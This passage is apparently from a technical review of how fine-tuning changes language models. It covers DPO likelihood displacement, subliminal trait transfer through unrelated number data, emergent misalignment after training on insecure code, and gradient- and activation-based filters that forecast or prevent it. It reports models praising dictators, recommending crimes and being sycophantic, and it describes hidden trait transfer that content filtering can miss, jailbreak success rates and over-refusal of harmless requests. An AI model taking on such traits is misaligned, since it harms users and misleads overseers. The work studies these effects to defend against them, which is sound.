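The formula uses a new kernel at each step. To explain trends over many steps, Ren and Sutherland assume only that an example's relative influence on other examples stays fairly stable. This assumption is weaker than lazy training, because the kernel could grow tenfold without violating it if its larger entries stayed larger than the others. They think a constant kernel is probably too strong an assumption for fine-tuning language models.

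In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the size of the kernel changed considerably, but the ranking of which digits most affected which others stayed fairly stable after the early passes. Computing the full kernel for language models took too much computation, so the test used a lower bound on the kernel's size, obtained by dividing the observed changes in log-probability by the sizes of A and G. The bound was fairly stable, but this is weak evidence that the kernel was stable, because the bound comes from the same changes that the kernel is supposed to explain, and a kernel can keep its size while changing direction.

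The supervised experiments used Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights and 5,000 training examples. The probability of the trained answers rose throughout training. Rephrased versions, which weren't in the training data, became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. One explanation from the decomposition is that similar answers share some of the upward push, but G shrinks as the model learns, and the rising probability of the trained answers keeps lowering that of all the others. Randomly ordered words, which share little of the push, became less likely from the start.

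The models also became more likely to answer one question with the answer they had been trained to give to another. Ren and Sutherland suggest this may contribute to hallucination. A refusal trained on many harmful prompts might spread to other prompts in the same way, but Ren and Sutherland didn't test refusals.

### Learning from pairs of answers

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of good answers, while preference training also lowers the probability of worse ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), does this without reinforcement learning. Each example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and the loss is

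−log σ(β [log π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)])

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, π_ref is usually the model before preference training, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to π_ref.

The loss depends only on the margin between the two answers' log-probabilities. If these go from −100 and −105 to −120 and −140, the margin grows from 5 to 20 and the loss falls, even though the preferred answer has become about 500 million times less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both probabilities falling in this way on Pythia-410M.

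The first-order approximation is enough to show how this can happen. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A DPO step moves the weights in the direction g⁺ − g⁻, so the log-probabilities change in proportion to

preferred: ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻

rejected: g⁺ · g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²

The preferred answer becomes less likely whenever g⁺ · g⁻ is larger than ‖g⁺‖². For example, if g⁺ = (1, 0) and g⁻ = (2, 1), the change is −1 for the preferred answer and −3 for the other, so the margin grows by 2 even though both answers become less likely.

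### Pushing down an unlikely answer

Lowering one answer's probability can also have side effects through the softmax alone. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request with probability 0.70, refuses politely with probability 0.29 and refuses rudely with probability 0.01. By Ren and Sutherland's formula, a unit step on the logits to make the rude refusal less likely lowers its logit by 0.99 and raises the logits of compliance and polite refusal by their current probabilities, 0.70 and 0.29.

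| Answer | Before | Change in logit | After | First-order prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.783 | 0.795 |
| Refuse politely | 0.29 | +0.29 | 0.215 | 0.210 |
| Refuse rudely | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 | −0.006 |

The polite refusal becomes less likely even though the step didn't target it. Its logit rises, but the logit for complying rises by 0.41 more. The first-order formula gets the direction right for all three answers and comes close for the polite refusal, but it predicts a negative probability for the rude one.

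Ren and Sutherland prove that in a simple softmax classifier, a training step that lowers the probability of a rejected answer always raises the probability of the most likely other answer. They call this the squeezing effect. The remaining answers tend to lose more probability when the distribution is already concentrated on a few answers, and when the rejected answer is already unlikely.

DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, which can cancel the effect. If the polite refusal is the preferred answer to the same prompt, a unit step raises its logit by 1, lowers that of the rude refusal by 1 and leaves the third unchanged. The polite refusal's probability then rises to 0.528. The cancellation is incomplete for longer answers because, after the first differing token, the model predicts the two answers' tokens in different contexts. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this and leave the interaction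 between the two pushes to later work.

In their DPO experiments, the preferred answers, the rejected answers and rephrased versions of both all became less likely. To find out where the probability went, they tracked the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. DPO was reinforcing outputs that were already likely, which need not be good answers.

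They also tested a remedy on Qwen1.5-1.8B by including the rejected answers in supervised fine-tuning, to make them more likely when DPO began. Before DPO, this model won about 47% of comparisons with a normally trained one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku. This supports the explanation, although the extra supervised data could have helped in other ways. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the squeezing effect to errors that grow rapidly in the directions where the loss curves most.

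### When training on refusals reduces refusals

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 works that report falling probabilities for both the preferred and the dispreferred answer under DPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues call the fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". They reproduced it by training on a single prompt that asks whether the model agrees with a statement, using one-token answers. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

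| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Opposed or less certain answers that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Razin and colleagues explain these results by the way the model represents tokens. The softmax alone can't explain them, because both answers are single tokens that follow the same prompt. The model converts the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and a token's logit is the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector. Suppose the token vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes". Training to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which is (−1, −1). A step of exactly this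 size lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 3, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. Training also changes the token vectors, which raises the logit of "No" but may not raise it enough to offset the fall.

The same problem can undermine safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two answers to every unsafe prompt in a benchmark, and labelled refusals as better than compliant answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so another model chose the better one. They then trained each chat model with DPO, solely to make it refuse unsafe prompts. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

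Ren and Sutherland expect less squeezing when a model writes its own training answers, because the rejected answers are then unlikely to be very improbable. These models wrote their own answers, so this precaution isn't enough.

To find the harmful pairs before training, Razin and colleagues developed the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

where H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. This has the same form as the condition g⁺ · g⁻ > ‖g⁺‖², with embeddings in place of gradients. The theory behind it considers infinitely small steps and treats the hidden embeddings as if training could change each one directly.

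Razin and colleagues tested the score by training models on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores. On UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, subsets with higher scores always produced a larger fall in the preferred answers' probability, and the lowest-scoring subsets produced a rise. Edit distance, which counts differences in wording, was not a useful predictor. In this case, the score, which is available before training, correctly ranked the results of short runs. It doesn't identify which answers will gain the lost probability, which they say is hard to characterize in general.

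In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented the fall but raised refusals less. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) similarly reports that a supervised term largely suppressed the fall in preferred answers, though it didn't test DPO without that term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that DPO tends to harm mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct, so displaced probability is more likely to go to wrong ones.

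Downward pushes also occur in reinforcement learning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the decomposition to GRPO, which compares several of the model's own answers to the same prompt.

### Learning from a teacher's unrelated outputs

Training can also pass on behaviour that does not appear in its examples. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a "teacher" model with a trait, such as a fondness for cats, write sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes acquired the trait.

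Their theorem explains why this is possible when both models start from the same weights θ0. For the squared error, the argument is short:

1. Training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount τ. To first order, this changes its outputs on the student's training inputs by Jτ, where J contains the gradients of those outputs at θ0.
2. The student takes one gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, which moves its weights by ηJᵀJτ.
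3. The inner product of the two movements is η‖Jτ‖², which can't be negative.

Up to a constant, this is the quantity τᵀGτ that Porrello and colleagues penalized to stop task vectors from interfering with each other. If the teacher took one small gradient step on its own loss, then to first order the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, whatever inputs the student trains on.

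The guarantee requires a shared starting point, a small change in the teacher and one small gradient descent step by the student. For the inner product to be positive, the teacher's change must also affect the outputs the student copies, so that Jτ isn't zero. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change.

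Even a single step towards the teacher can cover very little of the distance to it. Suppose the teacher's weight change is τ = (1, 1) and the student copies one output with gradient (3, −2). The teacher's change raises that output by 1, and the student can match this exactly by moving its weights by about (0.23, −0.15). That move covers only about 4% of the distance in the teacher's direction, and it shifts the second weight the wrong way.

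### Subliminal learning beyond one step

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the alignment lasts. They repeated an experiment by Cloud and colleagues with a small network that has ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A teacher network learned to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. A student network started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to copy its three extra outputs on images of random noise. After about 300 steps, the students classified digits with an average accuracy of 55.3% over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

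The gradients for copying the teacher and for classifying digits pointed partly in the same direction on 78% of the steps, but their average cosine was only 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part whenever the cosine was positive, the student's accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%, though it copied the extra outputs just as well. So a small alignment, repeated over many steps, can have a large effect.

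The experiment supports a first-order account of each step because the gradients were recalculated during training, but it doesn't show that the kernel at θ0 could have predicted the final accuracy. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) express the transfer in this experiment through the eNTK between the extra outputs and the digit outputs. In the one-step case, the resulting change can't oppose the teacher's update, but they note that this symmetry breaks when the weights drift over many steps.

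The language-model experiments depart much further from the theorem. In a common version, the teacher is the original model instructed to love cats, so its weights haven't changed and τ is zero. The student also trains on sampled text instead of the teacher's full output probabilities.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer depends heavily on the training method and the prompt. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. After rank-32 LoRA training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. At rank 256, the figure with the training prompt was 22.0%, and with full fine-tuning the effect disappeared.

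*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Plain SGD reached a training loss about as low as Adam's but didn't pass on the trait, whereas LoRA with Adam did so reliably. These results are consistent with the theorem, which allows the push towards the teacher to be arbitrarily small. But the theorem can't explain why the effect appeared only with LoRA and Adam, because it is about plain gradient descent and doesn't require low-rank updates.

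*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports the need for a shared starting point more generally. It argues that the student must share the internal structure through which a bias changes the teacher's outputs. This would explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data removes the effect. Filtering the data for harmful content may miss the signal, which doesn't depend on what the text means.

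## Forecasts of misbehaviour tested against actual training

Fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow subject can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions that had nothing to do with code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, mostly disappeared when the training prompts presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so looking for bad answers in a dataset isn't enough to predict what a model will learn from it. Several groups have tried to make better predictions using gradients or activations, and have checked them against models they trained.

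### A forecast from the first optimizer step

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the most direct test of a first-order forecast. It covers a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, fine-tuned with LoRA.

A forecast from gradients needs an outcome that one can differentiate. Nadaf collected 195 pairs of fixed answers to questions unrelated to the training data. A judge model had rated one answer in each pair misaligned and the other aligned, and the two were of similar length. The margin for pair i is

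Mᵢ(θ) = log π(misaligned answer) − log π(aligned answer)

Before fine-tuning it averaged −79 nats (units of the natural logarithm), so the model strongly preferred the aligned answers.

The predictor is the effect of the first Adam step on this margin. Adam has no earlier gradients to average at this point, so it follows the sign rule that Malladi and colleagues used for their kernel. If g is the gradient of the training loss over 64 examples, the margin changes per unit of step by

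Rᵢ = ∇Mᵢ(θ0) · (−sign(g))

A positive value means that the step shifts probability towards the misaligned answer.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on the insecure code and on its educational version, using three random seeds for each. The margins were measured at six points up to step 375, the end of one pass through the data. Across 75 groups of related prompts, the correlation between Rᵢ and the actual change in the margin was between 0.77 and 0.80 at every point. A gradient computed before training therefore accounted for about 60% of the variation between groups.

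The 375-step runs hardly tested the forecast beyond step 20, because nearly all the change in the average margin had happened by then. In the insecure-code runs the average margin had risen by 37.4 nats at step 20 and by 39.5 at step 375. In the educational runs it had risen by 34.5 and 35.0 nats at the same steps. The later correlations therefore mostly measure the early change again. The levelling off of the margin isn't evidence against linearity, because a linearized model would also level off once its training errors were small.

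### What the forecast picks up

The correlation shows which prompts' margins change, but doesn't show which dataset caused the change. Some margins shift easily under any training, and the values of Rᵢ from one dataset predicted the changes under the other nearly as well. To compare datasets, Nadaf used the cosine between the first step and the gradient of the margin, which ignores the length of both.

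| Direction in weight space | Average cosine with the margin's gradient |
|---|---|
| First step on insecure code, with the answers shuffled between prompts | 0.0317 |
| First step on ordinary helpful chat | 0.0235 |
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step on secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step on insecure code with the educational framing | 0.0179 |
| Whole weight change of three misaligned models | 0.0028 to 0.0037 |
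| Random direction | 0.000003 |

Every real dataset pushes the model towards the misaligned answers, and harmless chat does so more than insecure code. A developer who screened datasets with this score would throw out the chat data first. Nadaf couldn't establish why all the real datasets push the model in this direction.

The framing of the code matters when the prompts are held fixed. The first step on insecure code raised the margin more than the first step on the educational version in 69% of the prompt groups, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the difference is only about 7% of the increase common to both. Multiplying this difference by the regression slope predicts that the insecure runs should end about 2 nats higher. They ended 4.5 nats higher, after the margin rose by at least 35 nats in both sets of runs.

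The last rows of the table concern the end of training. Nadaf took three published models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and found that their total weight changes point towards the misaligned answers five to seven times less than a first step on insecure code does. The comparison is between models trained on different subjects, and a large update can raise the margin substantially even if its cosine with the gradient is small. Still, the updates that produced misaligned models lie mostly outside the direction of the gradient at θ0. Nadaf concludes that the first-order approximation describes the start of training but not where it ends.

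### Margins and judged answers

Nadaf also let the fine-tuned models write their own answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used most. A Qwen model with 72 billion weights scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. None of the original model's 400 answers was misaligned. The misalignment rate was 1.8 to 5.2% in the insecure-code runs and 4.5 to 8.0% in the educational runs. If anything, the educational runs were more misaligned, which is the opposite of what the gradients and margins indicated.

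These rates amount to only 7 to 32 answers per run, too few to establish a real reversal. They also don't support treating the first-step difference as a warning about insecure code.

A margin can change a lot without visibly changing what the model writes, because it compares only two specific answers. If it starts at −79 nats and rises by 40, the aligned answer is still about 10¹⁷ times as likely as the misaligned one. The model will almost never write either answer word for word, and its output depends on the probabilities of an enormous number of others.

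Models that assign similar log-probabilities to misaligned answers can also behave very differently. In another experiment, Nadaf trained the model on either a mixture of bad data from four domains or a harmless mixture of the same size and spread. The bad mixture raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 128 nats, and the harmless one raised it by 115. But judges found 26.9% of answers misaligned after the bad mixture and 1.0% after the harmless one.

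A result can reverse depending on whether it is measured by the log-probability of the misaligned answers alone or by the full margin, which subtracts the log-probability of the aligned answers. Nadaf compared joint training on all four bad domains with adding four separately trained task vectors. Joint training raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than addition did. But it raised that of the aligned answers by even more, so the full margin was 9.2 nats lower with joint training.

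Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, warn that a model's preference between fixed answers does not directly estimate what it generates. They measured both in three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On nine test prompts, the models' average preference margins between the two fixed answers were close to zero, from −0.022 to 0.013 nats per token, yet the models wrote misaligned answers to the same prompts 39 to 51% of the time.

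Nadaf tested one remedy on gradients but didn't train models with it. Framing the training prompts so that bad answers are unsurprising reduced the first training step's push towards misaligned answers. The reduction was slightly larger than the difference in push between insecure and educational code. Since that difference didn't show up in judged answers, the gradient result alone is weak evidence that the remedy works.

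### Blocking a direction in activations and in gradients

Much of the research on emergent misalignment looks at activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to a vector called the residual stream. Nadaf looked for directions in this vector that represent what kind of person is writing. He ran the original model on the same answer twice, with a system prompt that described the writer first as dangerously reckless and then as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflects the description. At each of three middle layers, this method gave a subspace of at most four dimensions, out of the vector's 5,120.

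Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice while removing this subspace from the activations. If the columns of Q are the directions, each vector h in the residual stream becomes

h − QQᵀh

After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of the answers were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the subspace during training, none of 2,100 answers were misaligned, even though the removal was switched off before testing. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension gave a rate of 27.5%.

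The corresponding operation on weights had no effect. Nadaf removed the same directions from the gradients of the matrices that write into the residual stream, so that training could not change what those matrices write along the subspace. The models gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time with this filter and 26.7% without it.

For example, suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, p for the persona and q for something else, both starting at zero. A trainable layer adds u to p and w to q, and a later frozen layer adds q to p, so p ends up as u + w. The training target is p = 1. If we delete the p part of the gradient, u stays at zero, but w can grow to 1, so p still reaches 1. If we instead set p to zero after the frozen layer, changing u or w has no effect on it, and neither weight receives any gradient through p.

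The tangent kernel adds up the effects of all the weights on an output, including indirect effects like that of w, but the gradient filter removes only the direct effects. This explanation fits Nadaf's finding that only 0.3% of the weight change in the published misaligned models writes directly along the persona directions. The direct effects still matter somewhat, since 11.5% of the answers were misaligned when Nadaf kept only that part of the gradient.

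The two experiments aren't perfectly matched, because the activation runs trained seven kinds of weight matrix and the gradient runs trained only two. The random subspace also carries much less of the model's normal activity than the persona subspace, so part of the difference could come from removing something the model uses heavily.

More seriously, the activation method also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The model gave bad financial advice on 90.2% of test questions without the method and on none with it. It may never have learned to give bad advice of any kind, but the financial score can't establish whether it did, because the score comes from the same alignment judge as the main result.

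There is better evidence that the subspace is related to misalignment. Adding its main direction to the activations of the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while a random vector of the same length produced none. But removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of its misaligned answers, so the model seems to have other ways of producing them.

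### Filtering training data by gradient similarity

Gradients can be used to forecast the effect of a whole dataset, and also to find the examples in it that cause harm. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, score each training example by how similar its gradient is to the gradients of unsafe answers. They compress each gradient heavily and compute it only for the last four transformer blocks. They also leave out the curvature correction that influence functions use, because they only need to rank the examples.

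Their first test used a Qwen model and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, both already misaligned by training on insecure code. They collected misaligned answers from each model and scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples against them. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 60.4% of the time for Qwen and 86.5% for Mistral, compared with 50% by chance. The scores used gradients from models already trained on the insecure code, so the test traces misbehaviour after training rather than forecasting it. It measures how well the score separates the two kinds of code, but not whether removing the high-scoring examples would have prevented the misalignment.

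The second test did involve retraining. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, against 43,469 prompts with unsafe answers, and removed the 20% with the highest scores. Scoring and filtering took about an hour on eight GPUs. They then trained three small models on the remaining examples, with three seeds each, and measured the success rate of GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply with a harmful request.

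| Attack success (%) | All data | Filtered by an AI judge | Filtered by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48 | 46 | 41 |

The gradient filter also did better than both an earlier gradient method and removing 20% of the data at random. It gave the lowest success rate on a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Accuracy on tests of general ability stayed about the same. The paper's headline figure of "up to 22%" is a relative reduction, which corresponds to about 11 percentage points for Qwen.

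This is good evidence that gradients contain useful information about safety that an AI judge misses when it reads the text. But it provides little evidence either way about whether fine-tuning is linear. Reddy and colleagues computed the gradients on a fourth model, Qwen 3 0.6B, so the scores can't be a first-order approximation of the models they trained. The scores probably capture some property of the examples that many models respond to similarly. The removed examples included many simple coding tasks and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the direct answers in these examples may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they haven't tested this.

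### Influence on a concept

A method that attributes a single unsafe answer to training data may pick out examples that merely share the answer's wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the answer with a direction in the activations that represents a trait, such as "evil". If v is that direction and a(x) is the activation on a test prompt x, the method estimates how much each training example raises v · a(x). It is otherwise an ordinary influence function, with the EK-FAC approximation to the curvature.

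The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematics with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, retrained with LoRA and had an AI judge score the model's answers for evil or sycophancy. The main baseline was the ordinary influence function.

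Removing the most influential examples substantially lowered the trait score in every case, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training only on the top-ranked examples raised the score. On insecure code, the evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on a highly ranked subset.

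These datasets make the test easier than real fine-tuning data would, because half the examples are deliberately bad. Any method that recognizes the bad half should do well, whether or not it predicts the effect of each example. Kowal and colleagues also tried OASST1, a real dataset of human-written conversations, on Qwen2-7B. Training on all of it raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and a test of conversational ability from 38 to 67. The best result came from a method that uses no gradients and ranks examples by the size of v · a. With only the safest 5% of the data, it reached the same ability score with an evil score of 0.8. However, all these evil scores are close to zero on a scale of 100, so there was little misbehaviour to remove.

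### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Influence functions predict the effect of giving an example slightly more or less weight. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions on ordinary fine-tuning data, rather than data where half the examples were deliberately bad. They used four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters: OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B.

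Their main target was abstention, where the model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. As the predictor, they used each training example's estimated influence on the log-probability of abstaining answers to 300 questions. They selected the 2.5% of examples with the most positive influence ("helpful") and the 2.5% with the most negative ("harmful"). They deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers, and retrained with the data in the same order. They then measured the share of unanswerable test questions on which the model abstained, and compared it with the result of making the same change to random examples.

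Deleting or doubling the selected examples had small, unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction, and other weights produced no consistent pattern. Rewriting the examples worked much better. Replacing the selected answers with abstentions made the models abstain more often, and replacing them with attempts to answer had the opposite effect. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

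Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests on OLMo2-7B. In the table, higher scores mean safer behaviour.

| Change to the training data | Predicted effect | Jailbreak prompts | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.2 | 84.1 |
| Double the weight of "helpful" examples | Safer | 77.9 | 81.6 |
| Double the weight of "harmful" examples | Less safe | 78.4 | 86.3 |
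| Delete "harmful" examples | Safer | 78.4 | 82.5 |
| Delete "helpful" examples | Less safe | 78.4 | 82.5 |
| Delete random examples | – | 76.3 | 80.6 |
| Rewrite "helpful" examples as refusals | – | 88.0 | 85.9 |
| Rewrite random examples as refusals | – | 79.5 | 84.4 |
| Rewrite "helpful" examples as compliance | – | 33.4 | 41.6 |
| Rewrite random examples as compliance | – | 34.6 | 63.1 |

On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, three of the four predictions had the wrong sign. Deleting the examples predicted to help gave the same scores on both tests as deleting those predicted to hurt.

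The large effects of rewriting answers don't support the first-order prediction, because the influence score was computed from the original answer's gradient, which rewriting replaces. The score seems to find prompts that are relevant to the behaviour, which would explain why new answers to them have a strong effect. This advantage isn't consistent, though. On the jailbreak prompts, teaching compliance with random examples did almost as much damage as with selected ones. Rewriting examples as refusals also worsened performance on XSTest, which checks for refusals of harmless requests, with the score falling from 51.6 to 25.2.

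It isn't clear why deletion worked for Reddy and colleagues and not here. They removed eight times as large a share of the data, left out the curvature correction and measured resistance to attacks, any of which could matter. One reason for Luo and colleagues' result may be that their predictor estimates changes in the log-probability of fixed answers, while they measured what the model writes. Nadaf's runs show that a good forecast of log-probabilities can still fail to predict what the model writes.

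### Predictors that are linear in activations

The direction v in Concept Influence is a persona vector, an idea Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A common way to compute one is to average the activations over answers that show a trait and subtract the average over answers that don't. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used this method to study altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. The dot product of v with an activation measures how strongly the trait is present.

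To forecast the effect of training on an answer y to a prompt x, Chen and colleagues' projection difference compares it with y′, the answer the model would give anyway:

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

If the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer, training on it should strengthen the trait. A developer can compute this difference before fine-tuning, without gradients.

The formula is linear in the activations, which is different from being linear in the weights. In the a·b·x example, the hidden activation is h = a·x and the output is b·h, which is exactly linear in h for any fixed b. But when x = 1 and both weights go from 1 to 2, the first-order approximation in the weights gives 3 instead of 4. A persona vector may therefore measure a trait well in a model whose fine-tuning is far from linear. Conversely, a model could be linear in its weights even if no single direction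 represents the trait.

Kowal and colleagues show what one has to assume to get from one kind of linearity to the other. Without the curvature correction, the influence of a training example on the trait is

vᵀ M g

where g is the push that the example gives to its own activations, and M is the product of two matrices of derivatives, one for the test input and one for the training input. M is a tangent kernel for activations. They then replace M with the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that every push carries over unchanged to every other input. Finally, they replace g with the difference between the two activations, which is a rough substitution. So the projection difference comes from leaving the tangent kernel out, and its success can't be evidence that the kernel is accurate.

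In the retraining tests, the projection difference did better than ordinary influence functions when the training data was close to the trait, as with misaligned opinions and bad medical advice. It was less reliable than the gradient methods on mathematics data containing mistakes. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the projection difference, 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, and 57 seconds when ranking by v · a alone.

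Activations can also help predict which questions a misaligned model will answer badly. For *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of 32-billion-weight Qwen models on test questions before narrow fine-tuning. They then fitted a regression from these activations to an AI judge's scores for the same models' answers after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fit, the regression explained 20 to 50% of the variation in scores. The outcome here is judged behaviour, unlike the margin in Nadaf's study. But the regression needs scores from a model that has already been fine-tuned, so it can be used to predict scores on some test questions from scores on others, but can't be used to predict in advance whether a new dataset will be harmful.

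### Forecasts without gradients

A simpler relation appears if one waits until after training. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, then had an AI judge measure how often the behaviour appeared in that domain and in others. They converted each rate p to Φ⁻¹(p), the point below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies. In these units the rates in two domains fall close to a straight line:

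Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

The same line roughly fits all five models. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four of them and predicted the fifth, it typically explained 67% of the variation for unsafe answers and 94% for sycophancy. The line relates two measured behaviours and has no direct connection to the weights.

The slope β measures how far the behaviour spreads for a given amount of learning. Weight decay and LoRA changed it by at most 0.13 on Qwen2.5-14B. They mostly reduced misbehaviour elsewhere by making the model learn less of the trained behaviour. Training only some of the layers changed the slope more. For medical training data and do-it-yourself questions, it was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. If training raised the unsafe rate on medical questions from 50% to 84%, a rate of 20% on do-it-yourself questions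 would rise to about 42% in the first case and 32% in the second.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) forecasts misbehaviour before training by having an AI system read the data. Its benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, and the task is to predict whether fine-tuning will significantly increase a given misbehaviour. The best forecaster combines the AI system's rating of the dataset with how common the misbehaviour is in general and how prone the model already is to it. It was tested on models and datasets it hadn't seen, using pairs of cases in which the misbehaviour rose in one and not in the other, and it ranked 80% of the pairs correctly. Frontier models asked directly for a forecast ranked between 48 and 65% correctly.

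The best forecaster's probabilities had an average squared error of 0.134. Misbehaviour rose in about 22% of the test cases, and always forecasting 22% would have given an error of about 0.17, so the improvement is moderate. Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, which raises the same doubt as Nadaf's margins. Filtering a real dataset with their forecasts usually led to less misbehaviour on these questions. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, concerning behaviour rose by 0.09 with filtering and 0.13 without it, a difference within the margin of error.

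## From average accuracy to a claim about safety training

Suppose the first-order approximation predicts ordinary fine-tuning well on average. To conclude that it will also predict how a model behaves after safety training, a developer needs five premises:

1. Training stays in the region where the approximation is accurate.
2. The developer knows the training data in advance.
3. Behaviour varies smoothly with the logits, so a small error in the logits makes only a small difference to what the model does.
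4. Accuracy on typical prompts carries over to rare prompts, and to adversarial ones that someone has designed to make the model misbehave.
5. Results from small models hold for large ones.

The forecast can fail if any one of these is false, however well the others hold.

### How far the weights move

Preference training and reinforcement learning move the weights very little. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) compared released versions of open models from before and after each stage of training, and divided the length of the weight change by the length of the weight vector. This ratio was between 0.04% and 0.15% for DPO and reinforcement learning, compared with about 15% for supervised fine-tuning of Olmo-3-7B.

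These small updates have large effects, though. Shiromani also used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much each update shifts the model's next-token probabilities, compared with a random update of the same size. The shift was about 5 times as large for supervised fine-tuning, 400 to 1,500 times for reinforcement learning and 400 to 23,000 times for DPO.

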